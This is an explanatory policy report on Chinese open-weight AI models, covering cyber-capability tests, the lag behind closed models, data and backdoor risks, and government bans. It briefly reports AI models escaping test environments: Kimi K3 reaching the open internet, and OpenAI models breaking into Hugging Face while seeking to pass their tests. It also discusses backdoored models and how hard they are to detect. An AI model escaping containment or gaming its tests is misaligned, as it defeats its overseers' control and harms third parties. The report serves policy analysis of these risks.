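NIST concludes from these results that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no human defenders or defensive software, and the exercise did not penalize models for setting off alarms. The designers had also made sure that the exercise could be completed. Finishing it is therefore weak evidence that K3 could break into a well-run bank, but the result is more relevant to the many small companies that don't monitor their networks.

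### Measuring the lag in months

One way to express such results is to count the months between a model's release and that of a closed model that scored about the same. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

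AISI used 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and several simulated networks, including The Last Ones. The table shows AISI's results beside CAISI's.

| Model and release | Tester | Test | Closest closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| | AISI | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
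| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| | AISI | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

The third row does not quite fit AISI's headline. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older, which was itself below the frontier. The range of four to seven months better describes GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time. Defenders need that figure because an attacker can download whichever model is best. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall when it loses track of a long job rather than because it lacks a hacking skill.

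AISI warns against applying its figures outside cyber. The gap can vary by field. CAISI found GLM-5.2 to be four months behind in cyber but about six overall, so a government worried about biological weapons would need a separate measurement. For general ability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months between open and closed models, based on outside data. CAISI's estimates for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both fall in that range, but the comparison is inexact. CAISI's eight-month figure for V4 Pro is the gap between China's best model and America's, while AISI compares open models with closed ones from any country.

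A lag in months also does not show how much more the leading models can do. If progress speeds up, China could stay exactly eight months behind while the gap between the two countries' scores widens.

### From a closed model to a download

AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen in April 2026, from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A defender who wanted to know when anyone could download a model of that strength could add the lag to the date:

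- With AISI's lag of four to seven months, the answer is August to November 2026.
- With the 2025 lag of six to ten months, it is October 2026 to February 2027.
- With CAISI's general figure of about eight months, it is December 2026.

Defenders should plan for the early end of the first range, because being ready too early usually does less harm than being ready too late. In this case, that left them about four months to find and repair flaws. Organisations with access to the closed models could use them to help. A country without such access would have had the same deadline but weaker tools.

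Whether the forecast came true depends on how closely a downloadable model has to match the April models. If completing The Last Ones once is enough, Kimi K3 qualified when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July, a few days before the first range began. If the model has to perform as well as the April models, K3 fell short. Mythos Preview had scored 57 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests and GPT-5.5 had scored 41, against K3's 32. The real gap may be slightly larger, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in the CAISI report and 24 in the joint test.

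Kimi K3.1 Pro is a stronger candidate. Its weights came out in November, at the end of the first range. Moonshot said the model beat its predecessor on an internal cyber test even after the company had removed cyber material from the new model's training. Nobody had independently verified the results when Moonshot announced them, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The stricter forecast is therefore still unsettled. AISI had cautioned in July that its measured lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jumps.

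Moonshot's decision also makes the lag harder to interpret. Its unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro did better on the company's cyber test than the version it published, so testers can no longer safely assume that its published weights are close to the best it can do. If more Chinese developers hold back cyber skills, the lag measured on published models will overstate how far behind the developers themselves are. Defenders against ordinary criminals would still want that figure, but an intelligence agency worried about what the Chinese state could use would need to estimate the developers' own lag.

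### Objections to the tests

CAISI works for a government that competes with China, and its mandate includes helping to secure American dominance in international technical standards. When it published the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". The Decoder suspects a political agenda behind the V4 Pro evaluation as well. It notes that CAISI's chart shows the gap between the two countries widening, but the independent Artificial Analysis index shows it staying roughly constant. Part of this difference could come from the scales, because a score out of 100 squeezes the best models together near the top, while CAISI's scale has no ceiling.

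CAISI can answer some of the suspicion with its methods. It committed to a set of benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, and it checks its set-up against the developer's own scores. It has also published findings that favour the foreign models, such as V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. AISI's results on short cyber tasks led it to compare GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, as CAISI did. Britain is an American ally, so this is not a fully neutral check, but AISI used its own tasks. The security company Irregular also ran the weights itself, and its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes strong skills in reverse engineering and exploit development.

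Political pressure could also affect which results are published, and readers can't check tests that the government withholds. Representative Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship. The V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 evaluations have no section on the subject, although the White House asked for such tests in its AI plan. Khanna also asked about reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments. CAISI had lost two directors since April, one of them four days into the job.

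Another complaint is that CAISI compares bare Chinese weights with American products that have several layers of protection. This is true of the tests for hijacking and malicious requests, in which CAISI leaves the American models' outer filters on and adds none to the Chinese models. CAISI's reason is that people would use the American models as a service and download the Chinese ones. The complaint is mistaken about the ability tests, because CAISI switches the American filters off for those.

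CAISI's tests are a fair guide for a company that runs GLM-5.2 as it comes, but a less reliable one for a company that adds its own filters. They provide little evidence about Z.ai's own online service, which CAISI did not test. CAISI acknowledges that tests of the developers' services might give different results. This matters because the most common official measure is a ban on an app or website, and these tests do not cover those services.

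The choice of comparison models can change a result even more. In 2025, the headline comparison was with the best American model on each task, and most of those were closed. An organisation that wanted to run a model on its own machines could not choose GPT-5. Its American option in the evaluation was gpt-oss. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's December table, losing only on the two cyber tests. The same data therefore support the conclusion that DeepSeek trails for customers who buy access to a model but leads for many who host their own.

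Cost comparisons are just as sensitive, because they depend on which American model is chosen. For V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap model, and CAISI found moderate savings with V4 Pro on most tasks. AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which had similar cyber skills. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, or about one forty-fifth as much. Neither result is wrong, because a company already using a small American model would save little by switching, while one using Opus for work that V4 Pro can do might save most of its bill. AISI used advertised prices, so actual savings could differ.

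### Testing what one bans

The main argument for testing a model that a state has decided to refuse is that a ban changes who lawfully uses the model at home but has little effect on attackers. A criminal in another country can download Kimi K3 regardless of American procurement rules. A hospital attacked by that criminal needs to know what K3 can do, even if it has never used a Chinese model, and it can get a rough idea from CAISI's and AISI's results.

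Banned models also enter a country under other names. Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's government partly funded and its makers launched as the country's largest model, is built on DeepSeek V3. People discovered this by reading its configuration files, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. A procurement office that excludes DeepSeek has to decide what to do about products like Rakuten's. It can decide much better if it knows which of the original model's weaknesses remain in the new version, which it can learn only by testing both.

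A government also needs fresh results to know whether a ban still makes sense, because the harm from each unit of use, an input to the earlier formula, changes with every release. Going by the 2025 figures, a jailbroken Chinese model would obey nearly any malicious request, but GLM-5.2 refused most of those CAISI tried nine months later. The two tests differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, the old figures would be a poor reason to exclude GLM-5.2, and its readiness to develop exploits might be a better one.

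Testing foreign models also has drawbacks. A public test can advertise the model, as when CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. A good result may encourage people to trust a model with faults nobody tested for. Testing agents is also risky in itself. Khanna's letter says that Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment in August and reached the open internet. These risks justify isolating the test machines properly and stating the limits of each result, but they are a weak case against testing, since other people will run the model with fewer precautions.

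The computing costs are modest. AISI estimates that one full run of GLM-5.2 on a simulated network costs about 46 dollars at advertised prices, so ten runs cost less than 500. Experts have to build the network first, which takes far more money and time, but a country can reuse it for every later model. Smaller states can read the American and British results, or share the work through joint testing, and spend their own money on what those results leave out, such as tests in their own languages. If a ban covers private use, researchers will need an exception like the one in the House bill of October 2026.

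The argument is just as strong for closed foreign models but harder to act on. A state that bars a foreign company's service may also lose the company's cooperation, and with it any chance of testing the model without its filters. It can still buy ordinary access through an intermediary, but it would be testing the filtered version under terms the developer can change at any time.

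## Risks of a foreign app and risks of downloaded weights

Most official bans target an app or a website, while most published tests examine downloaded weights. People who call foreign models a security risk can mean the app or the weights, and any of five dangers. A foreign state could obtain what users type. Someone abroad could change the model or switch it off. Attackers could exploit flaws in the software around the model. The model's answers could be slanted or censored. The developer could have trained a backdoor into the model, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular trigger. Self-hosting largely prevents data leaks and remote changes, but downloaded weights can still produce slanted answers or contain a backdoor.

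### User data and Chinese law

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave its reasons for excluding DeepSeek in an order dated 24 July 2026 and made public in October. According to the order, as quoted in ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, DeepSeek's sign-up process collects personal information and may "digitally fingerprint users", which means recognising a person or device by a combination of small characteristics. What users type is probably more revealing, since an official who pastes a draft policy into the app sends it to a server in China. South Korea's intelligence service warned in February 2025 that DeepSeek also records keyboard input patterns, which could identify individuals, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*.

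DHS adds that China's legal system gives the government "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure (Khaleej Times, *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies*, 2026). Critics of Chinese technology usually cite two statutes. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or state security bodies seek data for national security or criminal investigations. The 2021 law also requires officials to follow a strict approval procedure, but a foreign user is unlikely to learn of a request, let alone contest it.

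Under these laws, Beijing can demand DeepSeek's user data. It is not publicly known whether it has done so, and a secret demand would leave few traces. The legal power is reason enough for a government to be cautious about what its own staff may use, because it cannot get the data back afterwards.

The risk depends on where the model runs. DHS's claim about sign-up data covers only "DeepSeek-hosted instances" of the models, not self-hosted copies. If an American cloud company hosts the model, the data comes under American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities, with a warrant or similar order, demand data from an American provider even if the provider stores it abroad. A German hospital that moves from DeepSeek's app to an American host therefore gets better legal protection, but a foreign government can still demand its records.

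### Changes from a distance

Whoever runs a model can also change its answers. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) compared R1 on DeepSeek's own website with R1 on Amazon's cloud and six other systems, asking each 100 questions on China-sensitive topics. They measured how far each system's answers were from the others' in meaning. They also had an AI judge score features such as evasiveness and refusal, and compared each system's score with the median of the rest. This method needs no agreed list of correct answers, but the result depends on the comparison group, which was mostly Western.

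The version of R1 run by DeepSeek differed significantly from the other systems, but the version run by Amazon did not. On 100 questions about American politics, the two versions were almost indistinguishable. Meta's chatbot showed a similar pattern on 50 questions about Meta, while the open-weight Llama 4 model behind it did not. Filters or instructions added by the operator could explain both differences, and an operator can change these overnight without telling anyone.

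Self-hosting protects against such changes and against being cut off, but nobody repairs a self-hosted model automatically. Far.ai, a non-profit, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Google and xAI can patch their services for every customer at once, but an organisation that runs its own copy of a model has to learn about a flaw and install a corrected version itself.

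### "May contain malware"

In its order, DHS also warns that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, DHS cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The app is a separate program that sends text to the model. Its flaws are a good reason to delete it from an official's phone, but they are not evidence about the weights. Two earlier findings mentioned in VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* are not evidence about the weights either. The security firm Wiz found an exposed DeepSeek database, and NowSecure, which tests mobile apps, found problems in the iPhone app.

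A downloaded model could still carry malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can tamper with a model's weights or with the code that runs them. Malicious code in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners are the first defence against this familiar software problem, and developers can also publish weights in file formats that hold only numbers. Anyone who reposts a model could add malicious code, so a buyer should check that a copy matches the developer's original.

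Unlike malicious code, a backdoor learned in training consists of ordinary-looking numbers in the model's weights, so a virus scanner can't detect it. When officials call both "malware", they make it hard to tell which precautions would work.

The phrase "other security vulnerabilities" has better support, because NIST found DeepSeek's 2025 models unusually easy to hijack. A company that runs the model on its own machines still has this weakness. An attacker could make a hijacked agent send out confidential files even though neither DeepSeek nor Beijing can access those machines. DHS told agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their systems until they had removed DeepSeek. The same precaution makes sense for any company running an agent, whoever built the model.

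### Slanted answers

R1 can remain slanted when it runs outside DeepSeek's servers, although Amazon's version did not stand out on Chinese topics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security firm CrowdStrike ran R1's published weights directly, without DeepSeek's app or API. The model refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied. In some refusals, R1 first planned the code in detail, then replied only that it could not help. Because there was no outside filter, the refusals must have come from the weights.

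*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3 that its researchers associate with Chinese government positions. To test whether these features influence the models' answers, the researchers strengthened and weakened them while asking 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan.

A company with the weights can reduce the slant by training the model further. The slant may also disappear when someone uses a Chinese model to train another one. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a model for financial work on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two models on 152 pairs of similar questions, one about China and one that did not mention it. DeepSeek's model responded that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while CTGT's responded that the evidence showed that the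 state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", according to Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT studied only one pair of models and cannot explain why the censorship did not carry over, so other companies should test their own versions.

Local developers can also train censorship into a model. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* documents cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which local adaptations of Chinese models censor human rights content or promote narrower definitions of rights. In such cases, a user would learn more from knowing who adapted the model than who first trained it.

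How much a model's slant matters depends on the task. It could seriously mislead students who ask a school chatbot about Chinese history, and it might give an investor too rosy an account of the Chinese property market, but it has little obvious bearing on a program that sorts invoices. Scale also matters, because a slight slant in each answer could affect public opinion if enough people get their information this way. Chinese models' share of global AI workloads grew from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025, according to *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026).

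### Do political prompts make DeepSeek's code less secure?

CrowdStrike mainly wanted to find out whether political slant also affects work unrelated to politics. It wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography, and paired each task with 121 versions of the model's standing instructions. In one version, for example, the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts five times, for 30,250 answers per model. Another AI model graded the security of the code from 1 to 5. This grader was 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code when checked against a human's grades for 85 of the answers.

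Without any trigger words, 19 percent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 16 percent for a Western open model, according to Uren (2025) in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's figure rose to 27.2 percent, a relative increase of about 43 percent, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

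In a follow-up, CrowdStrike used a prompt about Uyghurs to ask R1 for a complete website with user accounts. The site R1 built let anyone open the administrator's page. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every version had severe flaws, and 35 percent stored passwords insecurely. Websites R1 built for a football fan club had milder flaws.

Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results, because the company gives an exact rate for the Tibetan control system but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. The size of the test, with 250 answers per wording, partly supports this suspicion. If those answers were independent and the wording had no effect, a difference this large would still appear about 3 percent of the time. Comparing 120 wordings with one baseline would therefore produce three or four such differences by chance, in either direction. CrowdStrike does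 report significantly worse code for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, and chance is less likely to produce such a consistent pattern. But the company gives no separate rates for these topics and sells security products, so independent replication matters.

The one direct attempt to repeat the test did not reproduce the result. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a forum post by gersonkroiz, describes work done in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. gersonkroiz tried two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each, and saw no noticeable difference.

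The replication is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, which remains unconfirmed. With 100 answers per condition, a test would detect a rise from 19 to 27 percent only a little over a quarter of the time. The replication's grader also judged about 85 percent of R1's ordinary code vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The researchers had no security background, and CrowdStrike had left out details they needed.

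Industry wording alone probably does not explain the Tibet result. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested seven models, including R1, with prompts that mentioned sectors such as energy and nuclear power but no political subjects. Automated scanners flagged 14.0 percent of the code from neutral prompts and 11.4 percent from industry prompts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of model had a more consistent effect, with rates ranging from 11.6 to 16.1 percent among models that answered every prompt with code.

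CrowdStrike's effect, if real, need not be deliberate. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to follow them could have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in others. Representative Darin LaHood told Politico that the research showed the Chinese Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal" against American security, but that claim goes well beyond the evidence. A company worried about the effect can test the model with its own instructions, and it should have someone review AI-written code in any case.

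### Backdoors

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a released frontier model. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026) reports that an August 2026 Rest of World article makes this point about major Chinese models. Albergotti likewise writes that no solid evidence has ever confirmed the fear. Datasaur (2026), a software vendor, reports that the security firm HiddenLayer examined R1 and found no sign of a country-specific backdoor.

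Backdoors are possible, however. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately built models with hidden behaviour, and several kinds of safety training failed to remove it, according to Microsoft. Ordinary testing is also unreliable, because such a model behaves normally almost all the time. A clean review is therefore only as reassuring as the reviewer's chance of finding a backdoor. If *p* is the probability of a backdoor before the review and *d* is the chance that the review would find one, the probability after a clean result is

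**p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)**

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model contains a backdoor. A clean result from a review that catches 20 percent of backdoors lowers that chance only to about 4 percent, while a clean result from one that catches 90 percent lowers it to about 0.5 percent. These figures are invented, and the real detection rate for the largest models is unknown. Microsoft has built a scanner that produced few false alarms, but tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, half a percent of Kimi K3's size. The scanner works best when the hidden behaviour is one fixed response, and it may miss other kinds.

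It also needs the weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they reach only through an API. A developer that runs its own service hardly needs a backdoor, since it can change the answers for chosen customers at any time.

Planting a backdoor in published weights would be riskier for the developer, because thousands of people would hold permanent copies of the evidence and a discovery could destroy the developer's foreign business. This suggests that backdoors are rare but does not prove it, since a developer might expect to be able to deny intent. The dispute over CrowdStrike's results shows how hard it is to prove that strange behaviour is deliberate.

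A government that can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still limit the damage by restricting what the model can access and control. A model that summarises documents on a machine with no internet connection cannot send them abroad. A model that can change a power grid's settings could do serious harm, so a small probability of a backdoor matters much more there.

### Do domestic models carry the same risks?

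People often respond to warnings about foreign models by saying that domestic ones have the same faults, which is largely true of slant. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. This is likely because American developers also train on text from China's censored media. Uren points out that Grok has generated emphatic claims that its owner, Elon Musk, is fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

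The reply also applies to security flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to pass their tests (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). These American models attacked an American company although no foreign state had planted anything in them. A government that checks only foreign models would miss such dangers.

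The reply is less convincing when the danger is a hostile government's power over the developer. The American government can subpoena OpenAI, inspect its servers and order it to fix a fault, but it can do none of this to DeepSeek. The Chinese government can more easily force DeepSeek than OpenAI to hand over data or plant a backdoor. A Pentagon employee therefore has good reason to treat the two companies' apps differently, even if both collect the same information. But a dissident who fears her own government might reasonably prefer the foreign app.

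When a "domestic" model is built on foreign weights, as Singapore's Sea-Lion is, the government can inspect the local company, but any slant or backdoor in the original may remain in the new model.

### The five risks by route

| Risk | Developer's own app or API | Third-party host | Self-hosting | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User data reaches a foreign state | Yes, if the developer's state demands it | The host's state can demand it; the developer's state normally cannot | No, unless the model or an attacker sends data out | Chinese law allows access; nobody has publicly shown that Beijing used it on DeepSeek's users |
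| Remote alteration or cut-off | Yes, at any time | Yes, by the host | No, but repairs don't arrive automatically either | The same model behaves differently on different services |
| Insecure surrounding software | Yes, in the app and the developer's servers | Yes, in the host's systems | Yes, in the user's own software and any code in the model files | Researchers found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app and an exposed database |
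| Slanted or censored answers | Yes, from both the weights and the operator's filters | Yes, from the weights; the host can add or reduce slant | Yes, from the weights; the user can retrain them | Several studies found slant in Chinese models, and some found it in American ones |
| Backdoor | Possible, and outsiders cannot scan the weights | Possible; the host can scan open weights | Possible; the user can scan the weights and isolate the machine | Researchers have built backdoored models; nobody has shown a deliberate one in a released frontier model |

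## Keeping foreign models out of government and the market

Governments acted first on the risk that is easiest to establish, the flow of user data to servers in China. Early in 2025, DeepSeek's app disappeared from app stores in South Korea and Italy after privacy regulators questioned the company. It returned in South Korea ten weeks later because DeepSeek agreed to change how it handled data. In Italy, the company denied that European law applied to it.

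### Conditions on entry in Seoul, Rome and Brussels

DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea on 15 February 2025, on the advice of the country's Personal Information Protection Commission. Existing users could keep using the app. The commission then found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to three companies in China and one in the United States without users' consent. The text of users' prompts had gone to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending prompts there on 10 April and published a privacy policy in Korean, and the app became available for download again on 28 April. The foreign, trade and defence ministries had blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February, according to The Korea Times, and the app's return to the public did not oblige them to lift the block.

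On 28 January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected, where it stored that data and whether it used it to train models. The companies behind the app replied that they did not operate in Italy. On 30 January, the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek cooperated more with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its answers could be false.

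Conditions like these work only if the developer wants the market more than it minds them. The Korean commission got a real improvement without permanently depriving anyone of the app. But it has no way to inspect DeepSeek's servers in China, so it cannot rule out that Chinese officials read the data there.

The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for any developer, domestic or foreign, that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Since 2 August 2025, these developers have had to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of these requirements unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.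 The largest Chinese training runs took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, so their developers must also notify the European Commission, test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Even without the systemic-risk rule, Moonshot could probably not claim the open-source exemption for Kimi K3, because the Commission's guidelines do not treat a licence as open if some commercial users need a separate agreement.

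The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

Collecting a fine from a company with no European office would be difficult. The guidelines partly solve this by making some European companies responsible. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the developer's duties. So does a company that retrains a model with more than about a third of the computing power used for the original. The Commission could collect a fine from a Munich software firm, but the firm doesn't have DeepSeek's training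 records, so it may be unable to write the required documentation and may choose another model.

### The American order against DeepSeek

American agencies first acted one at a time. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The White House confirmed that day that the National Security Council was reviewing the model, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Other agencies and several states then banned it for their own staff, but an order for all civilian agencies took almost eighteen months.

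The order rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which sets out a procedure:

1. The Federal Acquisition Security Council reviews a supplier and recommends an order. An official from the White House budget office chairs it, and its members include Homeland Security, Defense, Justice, Commerce and the intelligence director's office, according to Wiley Rein's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains And National Security* (2025).
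2. The supplier gets 30 days to respond, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) explains.
3. The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence decides whether to issue the order, each for a different part of government.
4. The supplier can challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC.

The government had rarely used this power. The first order, in September 2025, kept the software company Acronis out of intelligence agencies.

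Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the DeepSeek order on 24 July 2026, and his department (DHS) made it public on 19 October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June, but IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) and several other accounts give the July date. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. They can request an exception for a mission-critical need or the national interest, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decides. Requests were due within 60 days after the order was issued, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). If so, the period ended around 22 September, about four weeks before the order became public. A software supplier with a DeepSeek-based product would have learned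 of the order too late to ask its customer to request an exception.

Defence and intelligence have their own orders excluding DeepSeek, which Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) found in the government's online list of such orders. Neither order gives reasons, and the two define the products they cover differently. The civilian order is broader because it includes other companies' products built on DeepSeek. A congressional measure catalogued by ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, would keep the DeepSeek app off intelligence agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for research.

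Some of DHS's reasons for removing DeepSeek would apply to any chatbot. For example, it objects that DeepSeek's models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The order names no other Chinese developer, although Moonshot and Alibaba are subject to the same Chinese laws. It would not prevent an agency from replacing DeepSeek V4 with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

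### Tracing products built on DeepSeek

The civilian order requires agencies to remove other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but the purchasing clause quoted by The Legal 500 mentions only DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products. Read literally, these provisions would let an agency buy a product built on DeepSeek and then require the agency to remove it. No sensible purchasing officer would do so, and contractors have separate duties that discourage it. They must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors supplied such products or used them on government work, and report any they find within three business days. The standard contract clause limits this inquiry to information the contractor already has and does not require an audit, so a contractor whose supplier does not disclose its use of DeepSeek can comply and still deliver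 a DeepSeek-based tool.

Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, sees third-party products as a major tracking challenge. How hard they are to find depends on what the supplier did with DeepSeek:

| What the supplier did | How an agency could find out |
|---|---|
| Sends requests to DeepSeek's servers | Search network logs for DeepSeek's addresses |
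| Runs DeepSeek's weights, perhaps after further training | Read the model's configuration file, or compare its weights with DeepSeek's |
| Trained another model on DeepSeek's outputs | Ask for training records; the finished model shows little |
| Used DeepSeek to help write ordinary software | Ask the supplier; the software may show nothing |

Testing helps most with the second row. Further training usually changes weights only slightly, so a model that started as DeepSeek's stays recognisably close to it. To compare the weights, the agency needs either the supplier's weights or an independent examiner who can see them, and it should write this requirement into the contract before it buys. Configuration files are easier to check but can mislead. The file for Moonshot's Kimi K2 names DeepSeek's architecture because Moonshot borrowed the design, but Moonshot trained its own weights. It is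 unclear whether a borrowed design counts as a "DeepSeek implementation".

DeepSeek has itself made the third row less clear-cut. Alongside R1, it published smaller models that it had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. A supplier could sell one of the Llama-based models as a Llama product in good faith.

The defence department's treatment of Anthropic shows how the same law can cause confusion. In March 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of Claude. Mondaq's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* reports that different offices of the department sent contractors different forms, with different deadlines and wording. Some large contractors then wrote their own versions for subcontractors, who could find themselves certifying something the government had never asked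 for. CISA has a team to oversee the DeepSeek order, and a single form that separates the four cases in the table would avoid much of this confusion.

### Legal tools for a ban on private use

Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) relays a July 2026 CNBC report that the government was worried about American companies' growing use of Chinese models to cut costs. Later that month, after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Axios described four measures that officials had considered since 2025. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* lists them as the addition of Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, an official security warning, supply-chain rules against Chinese open models, and an order letting companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for failures. Officials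 who feared that regulation would slow innovation had stopped all four. Some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, have since left.

The hosting order would have been close to a ban, since no company can guarantee that a model with trillions of weights is free of hidden flaws. The other tools differ in what they forbid:

| Tool | What it restricts | Private use of the model | Example |
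|---|---|---|---|
| FASCSA order | Government purchases and use | Lawful | DeepSeek, 2026 |
| Entity List | Exports of American technology to the listed company | Lawful | Zhipu, 2025 |
| Treasury blocking sanctions | Nearly all dealings with the company, including payments | Paid use unlawful; free downloads uncertain | None against a major open-model developer by late November 2026 |
| Technology supply-chain rules | Named transactions, such as sales, updates or hosting | Depends on the rule | Kaspersky, 2024 |
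| A new law | Whatever Congress chooses, within the Constitution | Depends on the law | TikTok, 2024 |

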